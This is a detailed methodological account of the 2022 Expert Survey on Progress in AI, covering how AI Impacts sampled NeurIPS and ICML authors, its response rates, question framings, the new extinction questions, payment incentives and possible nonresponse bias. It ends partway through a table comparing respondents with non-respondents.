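# The 2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI: design, sampling and fielding

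## What the survey was and how its participants were chosen

The 2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (2022 ESPAI) asked machine learning researchers when artificial intelligence would outperform people and what would follow if it did. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, led by Katja Grace, ran the survey online between 12 June and 3 August 2022. The group contacted about 4,271 researchers and received 738 responses. The combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2059 of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), defined as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave a 5% probability to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction. Writers in the New York Times, The Economist, Bloomberg and Vox cited the survey in 2023.

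Surveys like this exist because there is no established method for forecasting AI. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the report on the next edition of the survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) treat researchers' predictions as one noisy source among several, because the people who build AI systems know the technology but are not experts in forecasting. Even a perfect average of their guesses would only give the view of the group they came from, so the usefulness of the 738 responses depends a good deal on which group that was.

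### Two predecessors

The 2022 survey was modelled on the 2016 ESPAI, which Grace ran with colleagues from AI Impacts, Oxford and Yale. As Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) report in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the 2016 population was every researcher who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences. They contacted 1,634 authors, collected answers between 3 May and 28 June 2016, and counted 352 responses, a response rate of 21%. However, their comparison of respondents with non-respondents includes 406 respondents. The 352 may therefore count only the fuller responses, so the 21% may not be directly comparable with a later rate that includes partial ones.

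Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) ran another, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress*. In late 2019 they wrote to all 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of the same two conferences and received 524 responses (20%). Two members of the team had worked on the 2016 ESPAI, but they reworded many questions. They asked their new participants about *human-level* machine intelligence, which arrives when machines can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The 2016 definition required machines to do every task, and to do it more cheaply as well. All else equal, people should expect the easier target sooner, yet Zhang and colleagues found that the date for a 50% chance had barely changed (2058 in the 2016 data, 2060 in theirs). Opinion may have been stable, or researchers may have become more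 sceptical while the easier definition offset the change.

AI Impacts wanted a comparison without this problem. Stein-Perlman and Grace explain in the main report, the web page *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), that the rewording left much of the 2019 data not directly comparable with 2016 or 2022, and that almost all of their own questions were identical to those of 2016. In her announcement, which Stein-Perlman reposted as *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), Grace called the new survey "as similar to the 2016 one as practical", apart from a couple of new questions she found too interesting to leave out. Markus Anderljung, a member of the 2019 team, pointed out in the comments that his team had also asked the 2016 respondents exactly the same questions again. Stein-Perlman agreed that those answers were comparable, but there were few of them. Of the 352 people recontacted,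 84 replied, and Zhang and colleagues could match only 49 to their earlier answers.

### Staff and money

Grace and Ben Weinstein-Raun ran the 2022 ESPAI. Zach Stein-Perlman, Weinstein-Raun and John Salvatier analysed the data. AI Impacts credited only Stein-Perlman and Weinstein-Raun with the analysis in the first version of the page, dated 3 August 2022, and added Salvatier later. Two of the four, Grace and Salvatier, had also co-written the 2017 paper on the 2016 ESPAI. AI Impacts also thanks Zhang and Noemi Dreksler, who are listed first and second on the 2019 survey, for their help.

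It is not clear exactly who paid for the 2022 survey. The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, encouraged the project, and AI Impacts expected it to provide the money, but FTX went bankrupt and the fund never did. In October 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, their paper on the 2023 edition, as a journal article covering both surveys. It names Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as funders but does not give separate amounts for the two years. Open Philanthropy lists a $345,000 grant to AI Impacts for an expert survey, but describes it as following support given in June 2022, the month the 2022 ESPAI opened, so this grant probably went to a later edition. It is unclear whether any of the June money went to the 2022 survey.

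### From the author lists to the contact list

The sampling frame (the list from which participants are drawn) was all authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2021. Grace notes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that most machine learning research appears at conferences, and researchers widely regard these two as top-tier. She argues that writing to every author she can reach at a named venue avoids both having to judge who counts as an expert and the skew that comes when people pass a survey around among their friends. However, this method gives a doctoral student with one co-authored paper the same weight as the head of a laboratory.

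Plenty of people who know about AI fall outside this frame:

- machine learning researchers who published elsewhere that year, or not at all
- engineers who build AI systems but do not write papers
- company researchers whose employers keep their work confidential
- people in robotics and other parts of AI that mostly publish at other venues
- professional forecasters, economists and others who study AI from outside.

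Grace and colleagues conceded in their 2017 paper that NIPS and ICML authors represent machine learning rather than AI as a whole. Some evidence suggests that this matters little for HLMI dates. They cite a 2017 survey in which Toby Walsh put an almost identical question to a broader range of specialists. The median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 among his AI experts and 2065 among his roboticists, compared with 2057 among the machine learning researchers in the 2016 ESPAI. The 2023 ESPAI allows a second check, because AI Impacts widened its sampling frame to six publication venues that year. NeurIPS and ICML authors made up 58% of the participants, and Grace and colleagues report that this group's opinions were very similar to those of the full sample. Both checks concern other academic specialists, so they give no information about people who do not publish.

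The sampling frame had also grown since 2016, although the selection rule was the same. In 2016, all the authors from two conferences yielded 1,634 contacts. In 2022, about half the authors from those conferences yielded 4,271, which implies roughly fivefold growth in six years. A field growing that fast must include many newcomers. AI Impacts therefore asked the same questions of people selected in the same way, but they were, in Stein-Perlman's words, "a mostly-new set of humans". A difference between the 2016 and 2022 averages can reflect changes in researchers' opinions, changes in who belonged to the field, or both.

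After listing the authors, AI Impacts randomly allocated them between its own survey and "a survey being run by others", which it does not name. In the preprint on the 2023 edition, Grace and colleagues describe the 2022 share as a randomly selected half. The split adds no bias, because random allocation should put students, professors, optimists and pessimists in each half in nearly the same proportions, and with thousands of people in each, chance differences will be small. It did reduce precision. If half of all researchers hold some opinion, a simple random sample of 738 would measure that share to within about 3.6 percentage points either way (at 95% confidence), and a sample twice as large to within about 2.6. Most questions went to only some of the participants, so the real margins are wider, but this is still sampling error and can be calculated.

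AI Impacts looked for email addresses in the papers published at the two conferences, in other public data, and in the records of the 2016 and 2019 surveys, and wrote only to people whose addresses it found. This step did not select people at random. People who had left research, or who appeared once in the middle of a long author list, were probably harder to trace than a professor with a home page. The old survey records can only have helped with people who had already published at these conferences in 2015 or 2018. Both effects would tilt the contact list towards established researchers.

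How much damage could this do? For an average, the error from missing people is

error = (share missing) × (average among those found − average among those missing).

AI Impacts has not published the number of names it started with in 2022, so the share for whom it found no address is unknown. For the 2023 edition, it collected about 21,800 names and found addresses for 92% of them. If 8% were missing in 2022 too, and those people expected HLMI ten years later on average than the rest, the contact list would give an average date 0.8 years too early, which is a tolerable error. The same calculation applies to people who were invited but did not respond. They made up more than 80% of those invited, so nonresponse is the main concern about representativeness.

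### The response rate

AI Impacts gives the number of people contacted as "approximately 4271" and the response rate as 17%. The division is simple:

738 / 4,271 = 17.3%.

Comparing this rate with those of other years takes more care because the denominators differ. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) leaves out addresses that bounced or failed, which is reasonable because those people never saw the invitation. Of 20,066 addresses, 1,607 (8%) bounced or failed, and the 2,778 responses were 15% of the remaining 18,459. Including the failed addresses lowers the rate to 13.8%. AI Impacts gives no bounce count for 2022, and the 17.3% appears to be based on everyone it wrote to.

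| Survey | Authors contacted | Number contacted | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 ESPAI | NIPS and ICML 2015 | 1,634 | 352 | 21.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues (2019 fieldwork) | ICML and NeurIPS 2018 | 2,652 | 524 | 19.8% |
| 2022 ESPAI | random half of NeurIPS and ICML 2021 | about 4,271 | 738 | 17.3% |
| 2023 ESPAI, failed addresses included | six venues, 2022 | 20,066 | 2,778 | 13.8% |
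| 2023 ESPAI, failed addresses removed | six venues, 2022 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15.0% |

If 8% of the 2022 addresses had also failed, about 3,929 would have worked, and the response rate would have been 738 / 3,929 = 18.8%. The 8% is only an illustration, since the true share could be higher or lower. But the published rates, 17% and 15%, make the two editions look closer than they were. When both rates are calculated over all addresses, or both over working addresses, the 2022 rate is between three and four points higher.

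Some of the 738 responses to the 2022 survey were partial, and only 536 people (73%) finished it, according to Grace and colleagues in the journal article. In 2023 AI Impacts counted anyone who answered at least one question, and 2,650 of the 2,778 (95%) finished. If only finished surveys are counted, and failed addresses are included for both years, the response rates are 12.5% for 2022 and 13.2% for 2023, which makes 2023 the year with the higher rate. A larger share of the people invited in 2022 started the survey, but a much larger share of those who started stopped partway. The 17% response rate for 2022 therefore overstates the response to questions near the end.

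### The matched panel

Alongside the main sample, AI Impacts set up a matched panel of people who had answered an earlier survey and would answer the same questions again. It contacted all researchers who had completed the 2016 ESPAI or the 2019 survey, at most 876 people (352 plus 524, less anyone who had taken part in both).

A panel avoids the problem of changing membership. If the same person gives a later date in 2022 than in 2016, an influx of newcomers cannot be the reason. A panel also needs fewer people to measure change. If people's two answers correlate at 0.6, for example, a panel of 100 measures the average change as precisely as two separate samples of 250 each, because comparing each person's answer with their own earlier one removes much of the variation between people.

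Comparing a participant's answers across surveys requires asking the same questions each time, but each participant in these surveys sees a random selection. Someone who had estimated the number of years until HLMI becomes 50% likely might, if the questions were drawn again, be asked for its probability within 20 years instead. People answer these two forms differently even though they are logically equivalent. AI Impacts therefore gave earlier participants the questions they had received before. It also added questions to their version that matched some from the 2019 survey, which made it slightly longer.

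One weakness of the panel is that it can only follow people who answered once and are willing to answer again. In the 2019 panel, 14% of those who replied had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not reply, although this difference did not significantly predict who replied once Zhang and colleagues controlled for other characteristics. Region matters because in 2016 the aggregate forecast for HLMI was 30 years among researchers with Asian first degrees and 74 years among those with North American ones. The panel is also small. Between 2016 and 2019, the forecast of the 49 matched people moved from 2062 to 2076, but this 14-year shift was not statistically significant.

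A larger panel in 2022 might have shown whether that shift was real. AI Impacts reports no panel results on the survey page, which it last updated in May 2023, and the main text of the 2025 journal article has none either. In both, the comparisons across years are between whole samples.

AI Impacts also has not made clear whether the 738 include the panel members. Some panel members had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 and were randomly assigned to this survey. They evidently count in both groups, since AI Impacts writes that they received their old questions so that they could "also" belong to the panel. It is unclear whether the 738 also include former participants who had no 2021 paper or were randomly assigned to the other survey. If they are counted in the 738 but not in the 4,271, the reported response rate is too high. Excluding fifty such people, for example, would lower it from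 17.3% to 16.1%. Their inclusion would also mean that part of the sample was selected for having answered this kind of survey before.

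## The questionnaire and what changed from 2016

The 2022 questionnaire runs to 42 pages in the form in which AI Impacts exported it from the survey software, but each participant saw only a small part of it. On the consent page, participants read that the survey would take about 15 minutes, that many questions involved substantial uncertainty, and that the researchers just wanted their best guesses. Seven numbered parts followed:

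1. when AI will reach human level, with questions either about HLMI or about the automation of jobs
2. whether an "intelligence explosion" would follow, in which AI that does research makes technological progress much faster
3. how good or bad HLMI would be for humanity in the long run
4. one of three topics: the causes of past AI progress, progress in the participant's own area, or how the participant's views compare with other people's
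5. when AI will be able to do particular tasks, from a list of 32 that includes folding laundry and writing a bestselling novel
6. AI safety research, or the probability that AI causes human extinction
7. the participant's background.

The export leaves out the rules for assigning questions, so this outline relies partly on how the blocks are numbered. For example, three blocks are labeled "4 of 7", which suggests each participant saw one of them. The extinction block has no number, but it comes between parts 6 and 7.

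One of the blocks in part 4 yields an indirect forecast of human-level AI. Participants stated how long they had worked in their area, and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If progress continues at the same pace,

years remaining = years worked × (1 − fraction covered) / fraction covered.

Someone who has seen a fifth of the distance covered in ten years would expect the rest to take another 40 years at the same rate. This method of extrapolation comes from the economist Robin Hanson, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the results page for the earlier survey. Hanson had found that it suggested much later dates than direct questions did.

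### HLMI and full automation of labor

The questionnaire defined HLMI as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts told participants to ignore any advantage that comes from being human, such as being accepted as a jury member, and to consider whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would adopt them. It also told them to assume that human scientific activity would continue "without major negative disruption".

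About 30% of the people who gave a usable answer in part 1 received a different set of questions. They first estimated when machines would be able to do four jobs better and more cheaply than people: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. Next they named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to become automatable, and estimated when that would happen. Finally, they were asked about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The instructions about juries and adoption were the same.

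Participants expected FAOL much later than HLMI, although the two ideas are very similar. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can presumably do every occupation too, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI. In the 2022 data, Grace and colleagues found a 50% date of 2164 for FAOL, more than a century after the date for HLMI. In 2016 they had found a 50% chance of FAOL in 122 years and of HLMI in 45.

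Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities in the paper on the 2023 edition. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues undisrupted. Thinking through particular jobs first may make people more cautious about all jobs. People may also picture physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. Or they may think FAOL requires adoption, despite the instruction.

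The 2016 medians give some support to the idea that the earlier questions matter. Participants gave a median of 100 years until a 50% chance of automating the occupation they had just named as among the last to be automated, and then 90 years for all occupations. FAOL cannot come before the automation of any single job, so 90 is too low given the previous answer. But it is much closer to 100 than to the 40 years that other participants gave for HLMI, so people may have started from the job they had just considered. The survey cannot confirm this, because the definition, the assumption about science and the preceding questions all differed between the FAOL and HLMI questions. AI Impacts could have isolated the effect of the preceding questions by asking some people about FAOL without first asking about particular jobs.

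The headline forecast of 2059 uses only the HLMI answers. AI Impacts had not yet analysed the FAOL answers when it published the forecast, and warned that 2059 was probably earlier than an estimate based on both would be.

### Asking for years and asking for probabilities

The timing questions also came in two forms. In the fixed-probabilities framing of the HLMI question, participants estimated how many years it would take for the probability of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years framing, participants estimated the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years.

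People asked for probabilities consistently give later forecasts than people asked for years, although the two forms of the question are logically equivalent. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, the original version of her announcement, Grace (2022) reported that a 50% chance of HLMI was 29 years away (2051) among people asked for years and 46 years away (2068) among people asked for probabilities.

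The framing effect also appears in the raw medians from 2016, so it is not just a product of the curves that AI Impacts fitted to the answers. When people estimated the time to a 50% chance, the median was 40 years, but when they estimated the probability within 40 years, the median was only 30%. Grace and colleagues found the effect again in 2023, with 17 years in one framing and 34 in the other.

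Grace and colleagues do not know which framing is more accurate, so they weight the two equally. The 2059 forecast is therefore roughly a midpoint between two different answers. A survey that used only the fixed-probabilities framing, the usual one before 2016, would have reported a date about eight years earlier. The choice of framing affects comparisons over time less, as long as each edition weights the two framings the same way.

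The HLMI question used 40 years by mistake. The questions about occupations, FAOL and the 32 tasks used periods of 10, 20 and 50 years. AI Impacts calls the 40 a typo on its page of 2016 results, and Grace and colleagues kept it in the 2023 edition for consistency with the earlier ones. Because every edition has the same error, it should not distort the trend for HLMI. It does prevent a direct comparison between HLMI and FAOL over the longest period, but the gap between them is too large for this to matter much. In 2016 the median probability was 30% for HLMI within 40 years and 3% for FAOL within 50.

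### How many people answered each question

AI Impacts gave each person a random selection of questions, which let the survey cover many topics in 15 minutes but reduced the number of answers to each question. Grace and colleagues give these counts for 2022. The last column shows the 95% margin of error for a share near 50% in a simple random sample of that size.

| Question | Answers in 2022 | Margin of error (percentage points) |
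|---|---|---|
| Long-run value of HLMI | 559 | ±4.1 |
| Date of HLMI, both framings | 461 | ±4.6 |
| Intelligence explosion, three questions | 339 to 386 | ±5.0 to ±5.3 |
| Date of FAOL, both framings | 202 | ±6.9 |
| Extinction through inability to control AI | 162 | ±7.7 |
| Extinction through AI advances in general | 149 | ±8.0 |

For the 162 people who answered the question about control, the calculation is

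1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 162) = 0.077,

or about 8 percentage points either way. If half of them gave some answer, the true share among all the researchers they represent could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 58%. The margin covers only the luck of the draw, and would be too small if the people who took part differed from those who did not.

Each of the 32 tasks probably received even fewer answers. In 2016 and 2023, each participant was asked about four tasks. If AI Impacts did the same in 2022, even 738 complete responses would have produced only about 92 answers per task, or 46 in each framing.

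Random assignment does not explain all of these reductions. In its methodology FAQ, AI Impacts attributes the small counts to random assignment rather than skipped questions, but its evidence comes from the 2023 survey, which 95% of participants finished. Only 73% finished in 2022. The question on the value of HLMI received 559 answers, close to the 536 people who finished, so AI Impacts may have asked everyone that question and lost the other answers to dropout. Random assignment and dropout both make estimates less precise, but dropout can also bias them.

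### The new extinction questions

In part 3, participants divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI, from "extremely good", with people flourishing much more than before as the example, to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in both 2016 and 2022. But it was unclear what people had in mind, since someone could regard a disaster as extremely bad without expecting it to end humanity. Grace thought the level of badness "seemed ambiguous in retrospect", so she added two questions. AI Impacts gave one or the other to some of the participants:

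- the probability that advances in AI will one day cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity
- the probability of human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing the same outcome.

The medians were 5% for the first question and 10% for the second. Grace concluded that people who answered the old question were not just describing lesser disasters as extremely bad. The means were 14% for "extremely bad" and 15.7% and 20.5% for the new questions, which also fits this reading.

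AI Impacts acknowledges in the FAQ that the new wording does not separate the probability of literal extinction from that of disempowerment, and that some participants wrote in risks other than extinction. Participants also assumed that HLMI would exist when they judged its value, but not when they judged the risk of extinction. Someone who doubts that HLMI will ever exist could reasonably give a lower answer to the new questions for that reason alone.

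The second question had the higher median, which is odd because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction. It cannot be more probable than all of them together. AI Impacts offers two explanations. The difference may be noise, since different people answered each question and the medians could differ by chance. Respondents may also have used the representativeness heuristic, which means judging how likely something is by how well it fits a familiar picture. A specific story about losing control may seem more plausible than a general statement that includes it.

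Noise could easily have produced the 2022 result. People tend to answer in round numbers, and Grace points out that the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. If 52% of one group and 48% of the other answered 5% or less, their medians would be 5% and 10%. That four-point difference would be well within the margin of error for the difference between the two shares, which is about 11 points for groups of 149 and 162.

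The means do not depend on this divide. In 2022 they differed by 4.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.6 to 10.2, which includes zero. But the 2023 ESPAI repeated both questions with many more people (1,321 and 661), and the medians were again 5% and 10%. The means were 16.2% and 19.4%, a difference of 3.2 points with an interval from about 0.9 to 5.5. Noise was a reasonable explanation in August 2022 but is now a weaker one, and the wording probably does raise the answers a little.

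That does not show that the representativeness heuristic was the cause. Some participants may have read the second question as asking how likely extinction would be *if* humans could not control AI, which would also raise their answers. AI Impacts could have checked by asking people to explain the question in their own words.

### Comparing the two questionnaires

When AI Impacts published the survey page in August 2022, it wrote that it had made a small number of changes since 2016 and that a list was "forthcoming". The page still had that note, and no list, in November 2026. AI Impacts may have published the list elsewhere, since its page on the 2023 edition links to a file described as full data on differences between surveys.

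The two sets of questions can also be compared directly, using AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* and the 2022 export. These are the differences in the questions themselves:

| Question | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of cheaper hardware on AI progress | Costs fell by a factor of 20 "over the last 10 years" | Costs fell by a factor of 20 "over the last n years" |
| Task: all Atari games | Some games "have posed problems" for deep Q-networks, an early type of game-playing AI | Some games "initially posed problems" for them |
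| Task: sorting long lists | Neural Turing Machines, a type of neural network with added memory, "have not been able to do this" | The original Neural Turing Machines "could not do this" |
| Extinction | No separate question | Two questions |
| Region of undergraduate study | No question | One question |

The pages before and after the questions also changed. The estimated time rose from 12 minutes in 2016 to 15 in 2022. Participants with questions about their rights could contact a research ethics committee at Yale in 2016 and Grace in 2022. The 2016 closing page had a note about payment and an invitation to an Oxford survey on automation and jobs, but the 2022 page had neither.

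The 2022 ESPAI kept the 2016 wording of the questions on HLMI, FAOL, the intelligence explosion, the value of HLMI and AI safety research. This is its main strength as a repeat survey, particularly because the 2019 survey had reworded many of the same questions. The extinction questions have no 2016 figures to compare with, but they are unlikely to have affected answers to the older questions because they came after them.

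The two task edits update the background notes. They might make the tasks sound slightly easier, because participants in 2022 no longer read that an existing method was still failing. But the edits affect only two of the 32 tasks, and most participants would have received neither.

The change to the hardware question is more serious. Participants in both years estimated how much less AI progress there would have been if hardware costs had fallen by a factor of only 5. The period was a specific decade in 2016 but an unspecified n years in 2022, presumably because a twentyfold fall no longer matched the previous ten years. The median answer rose from 50% to 60% less progress. The median for training data also rose by ten points, from 40% to 50%, with no change in wording, so the hardware increase may not reflect a growing belief in the importance of computing power. Only 64 people answered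 the hardware question in 2016, and 71 answered the one about data, so neither increase is strong evidence of a change in opinion.

The 2022 questionnaire added a question about region. The 2016 participants did not state where they had studied, so that year's figures for Asia and North America must have relied on information from outside the questionnaire. Any difference between the regional results for 2016 and 2022 could partly reflect this change of method.

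A question's meaning can change between surveys even when its wording stays the same. In both years, participants said how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with how much it currently did. The share choosing "more" or "much more" rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022, but "currently" referred to a different situation each time. If society was already giving the subject more attention in 2022, choosing "more" that year meant asking for a higher priority than it had in 2016.

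The timing questions have a similar problem, because participants counted years from the date of the survey. The forecast date for HLMI moved only two years earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2059. Counted in years from the survey, the forecast fell by eight, from 45 to 37, but six of those years were the time between the surveys.

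## Invitations, payment and nonresponse bias

AI Impacts invited researchers by email and accepted answers from 12 June to 3 August 2022. Grace (2023) wrote in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* that the invitation described the topic in very broad terms and did not mention AI risk. In a comment under that post, she added that the invitation did not mention timelines or AGI (artificial general intelligence) either.

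The first page of the survey was almost as vague. AI Impacts described "a study of progress in artificial intelligence" and said it was interested in the participant's understanding of the field. But the page also gave Katja Grace's name and AI Impacts email address, so anyone who recognised them could have guessed more about the subject before answering any questions.

The results have nonresponse bias if the 17% of people who responded had different opinions from those who didn't. Grace hoped to limit this bias by keeping the invitation vague and paying people.

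### Payment in 2022

AI Impacts offered most participants money. Grace gives the usual amount as $50 for a survey of about 15 minutes, or about $200 an hour. She also writes that people "in the final round" received the $50 offer "after some experimentation".

She does not describe the experimentation. Neither her post nor the later journal article gives the amounts offered in the earlier rounds, the number of people in each round or their response rates. The methods section of AI Impacts' survey page does not mention payment.

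It is also unclear whether AI Impacts invited a new batch of researchers in each round or made a better offer to people who had ignored an earlier email. In the second case, comparing early and late respondents would be a useful check for nonresponse bias, because survey researchers often treat people who answer late, or only after a better offer, as the closest available substitute for those who never answer. If late respondents were less worried about AI than early ones, non-respondents might be less worried still. The survey software recorded when each person took part, so AI Impacts could have made this comparison, but it does not appear to have published one.

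### How payment and a vague invitation could reduce bias

Some people will take a survey about AI because they have strong views on it. Grace wanted payment to be "a larger motivator than desire to express some particular view". If the $50 payment also attracts people without strong views, the respondents should resemble the field more closely.

Whether payment reduces nonresponse bias depends on whom it attracts. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 researchers, 300 are concerned about AI risk. Without payment, 20% of the concerned researchers and 10% of the others respond. The table shows two ways payment could raise these rates.

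| | Concerned people who respond (of 300) | Others who respond (of 700) | Response rate | Concerned share of respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 60 | 70 | 13% | 46% |
| Payment adds ten points to both groups' rates | 90 | 140 | 23% | 39% |
| Payment doubles both groups' rates | 120 | 140 | 26% | 46% |

The true share is 30%. Payment brings the estimate closer to that figure in the second row but not in the third, even though the third row has the highest response rate. A higher response rate alone therefore does not show that bias has fallen.

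Payment could also add bias, since fifty dollars probably matters more to a doctoral student than to a well-paid company researcher. Grace and colleagues defend paying respondents by citing a 2021 paper in which Ioana Marinescu and colleagues found that incentives can reduce bias in online employer reviews. That setting is rather different, because people who review an employer already know the subject and usually have an opinion about it.

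The vague invitation also meant that people could not decide to take part because of their opinions on AI risk unless they already knew that the survey covered it. But they found out once they started and could leave at any point, so some of the selection may have happened during the survey instead.

The question about the long-run value of HLMI illustrates how much nonresponse could matter. All 738 participants received it, as Grace and colleagues confirm in the journal article, but 179 did not answer it in 2022. Of the 559 who did, 48% (about 268 people) gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The share among all 738 would be 36% if none of the other 179 would have done so, and 61% if all of them would have.

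Far fewer people dropped out partway through the 2023 ESPAI, and the share of concerned respondents that year was 38%, lower than in 2022. Part of the difference may be due to unconcerned people dropping out in 2022. Dropout seems unlikely to explain all of it, because that would require only about 12 of the 179 people who dropped out to have been concerned.

### Did payment raise the response rate?

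Grace, who ran the survey, concluded in her comment that payment had "probably failed" to have the desired effect on response bias in 2022. This is her impression, and she gives no figures to support it.

A randomised pilot in 2023 gives stronger evidence for the opposite conclusion. On 11 October, AI Impacts invited two groups of 1,003 people, chosen at random from its list of 20,066 email addresses, and offered $50 to one group and nothing to the other. The paid group had "substantially higher response rates", according to Grace and colleagues, who then decided to offer the reward to everyone, including the unpaid group.

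They do not give the two response rates. With about 1,000 people in each group and a response rate near 15%, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than three percentage points, so a difference they call substantial is probably real.

Even so, Grace's impression of 2022 could be right. The pilot lasted only four days before AI Impacts invited everyone else on 15 October. Payment may have led people to answer sooner without leading many more to answer. It is impossible to tell from the pilot, because the unpaid group soon had the same offer. The 2022 survey stayed open for more than seven weeks, which gave slow or reluctant people much longer to respond.

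Neither year's evidence shows whether payment made the *answers* more representative. The pilot could have provided some evidence if Grace and colleagues had compared the two groups' opinions before extending the offer, but with perhaps a hundred responses in each group, they could have clearly detected only a large difference.

### How far nonresponse could shift a result

The 48% figure is a good test case for nonresponse bias. If it is treated, for simplicity, as the share of all 738 respondents, about 354 were "concerned", meaning they gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The other 3,533 people contacted did not respond.

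Suppose first that nothing at all is known about the non-respondents. The lowest possible share assumes that none of them were concerned, and the highest assumes that all of them were:

lowest share = 354 / 4,271 = 8%

highest share = (354 + 3,533) / 4,271 = 91%

Neither extreme is plausible. The range shows how much any estimate for the whole group depends on assumptions about people who did not answer. A larger survey with the same response rate would have an equally wide range.

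A more realistic approach is to assume that concerned people were some number of times as likely to respond as the others. Call this number *k*. Then

true share = (48 / k) / (48 / k + 52).

If concerned researchers were twice as likely to respond as others, they would make up 24 / (24 + 52), or about 32%, of the 4,271 researchers. That would be about 1,349 concerned researchers, of whom 26% responded, and 2,922 others, of whom 13% did.

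| Concerned people's likelihood of responding, compared with the others | Concerned share among everyone contacted |
|---|---|
| half as likely | 65% |
| equally likely | 48% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 38% |
| twice as likely | 32% |
| three times as likely | 24% |
| five times as likely | 16% |

Nonresponse bias could easily have skewed the estimate that about half of these researchers were concerned, but it is much less likely to explain the finding that a sizeable minority were. For the true share to be only 10%, about 83% of all concerned researchers would have had to respond, compared with 10% of everyone else. The invitation email was vague, so it is unlikely to have caused such a large difference in response rates.

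Nonresponse bias could also distort changes over time. Grace calls the growth in the most pessimistic group the most notable change since 2016. The share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 50% chance rose from 3% to 9%. A bias of the same relative strength in both years would have inflated both figures without creating the rise, but a bias that appeared only in 2022 could have created it. If these pessimists were no more likely than others to respond in 2016 but twice as likely in 2022, the true 2022 share would be 4.7%, and most of the rise would disappear. If they were three times as likely, the share would be 3.2%, almost the same as in 2016.

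### Criticism of who answered

It is reasonable to suspect that people concerned about AI were more likely to respond. They may care more about the subject, they may want the results to reflect their worries, and they are probably more likely to have heard of AI Impacts. The 2023 edition drew criticism in the press, including Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

One reader of Grace's post objected to the 2022 sample because the front page of the survey document carried the logos of AI Impacts and MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI). The reader concluded that respondents were "very likely" to be people who already knew of these organisations through LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a common topic. The text of the consent page gives Grace's name and AI Impacts address but does not mention MIRI. The basic point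 still holds for AI Impacts, because people could see its involvement before they agreed to take part.

"Very likely" is too strong, however. The reader offered no evidence about how many respondents knew of AI Impacts, and 738 authors from two large technical conferences are unlikely to have been mostly LessWrong readers. Another commenter pointed out that people who dislike LessWrong might also be keen to take the survey, which would push the results the other way. The same commenter was wrong to argue that sampling bias would probably be small because 700 people is a large sample. A large sample reduces random error, but if concerned people are twice as likely to respond, they will be overrepresented to the same degree among 700 respondents as among 70,000.

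When asked whether concerned researchers might be more likely to complete the survey, Grace said it was possible but that the effect was probably smaller than one might think. She cited the vague invitation and a comparison of respondents with non-respondents in 2016.

In their paper on the later edition, Grace and colleagues also reply that response rates of 15% and 17% are within the usual range for large expert surveys. They cite a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys by M. B. Hamilton, in which the median response rate was 26% and surveys with larger invitation lists tended to have lower rates. This counters the charge that researchers avoided this survey in particular, but it doesn't show that the results are free of bias, since other surveys with low response rates can be biased too.

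Second, very few respondents were deeply invested in the subject. In 2023, only 7.6% had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, and 10.3% had thought that much about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Grace and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that a large proportion of respondents treated the future of AI as an ideological issue.

That is a fair argument against the most extreme version of the criticism. Even if all of the 10.3% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, removing them from the 2023 results would lower the share who did so from 38% to 31%. However, people can be worried without having thought about the subject "a great deal", and there is no equivalent figure for the non-respondents. If only 2% of non-respondents had thought about it that much, 10.3% would be a sign of strong selection.

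AI Impacts also replies to critics in its FAQ that four differently worded questions about extinction or similar outcomes all gave medians of 5% or 10% in 2023. This helps address doubts about the wording of any one question, but not about nonresponse, because all the answers came from people who chose to take part.

### Comparing respondents with non-respondents

For the 2016 survey, Grace and her colleagues compared the demographics of respondents with those of a random group of non-respondents. She recalled in 2023 that the two groups "weren't very different". This is mildly reassuring about the 2022 survey, which used the same selection rule. However, the field had grown roughly fivefold, and the invitations and payment may have differed. AI Impacts does not appear to have published a similar check for 2022.

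The most detailed comparison of respondents and non-respondents comes from 2023. Grace and colleagues drew random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, and used public information to guess each person's gender, region, citations, year of starting a PhD, and whether they worked in industry or academia. The table shows the main differences in response and what the 2023 answers show about each group's opinions.

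| Group | Likelihood of responding, compared with the base rate | Opinions in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
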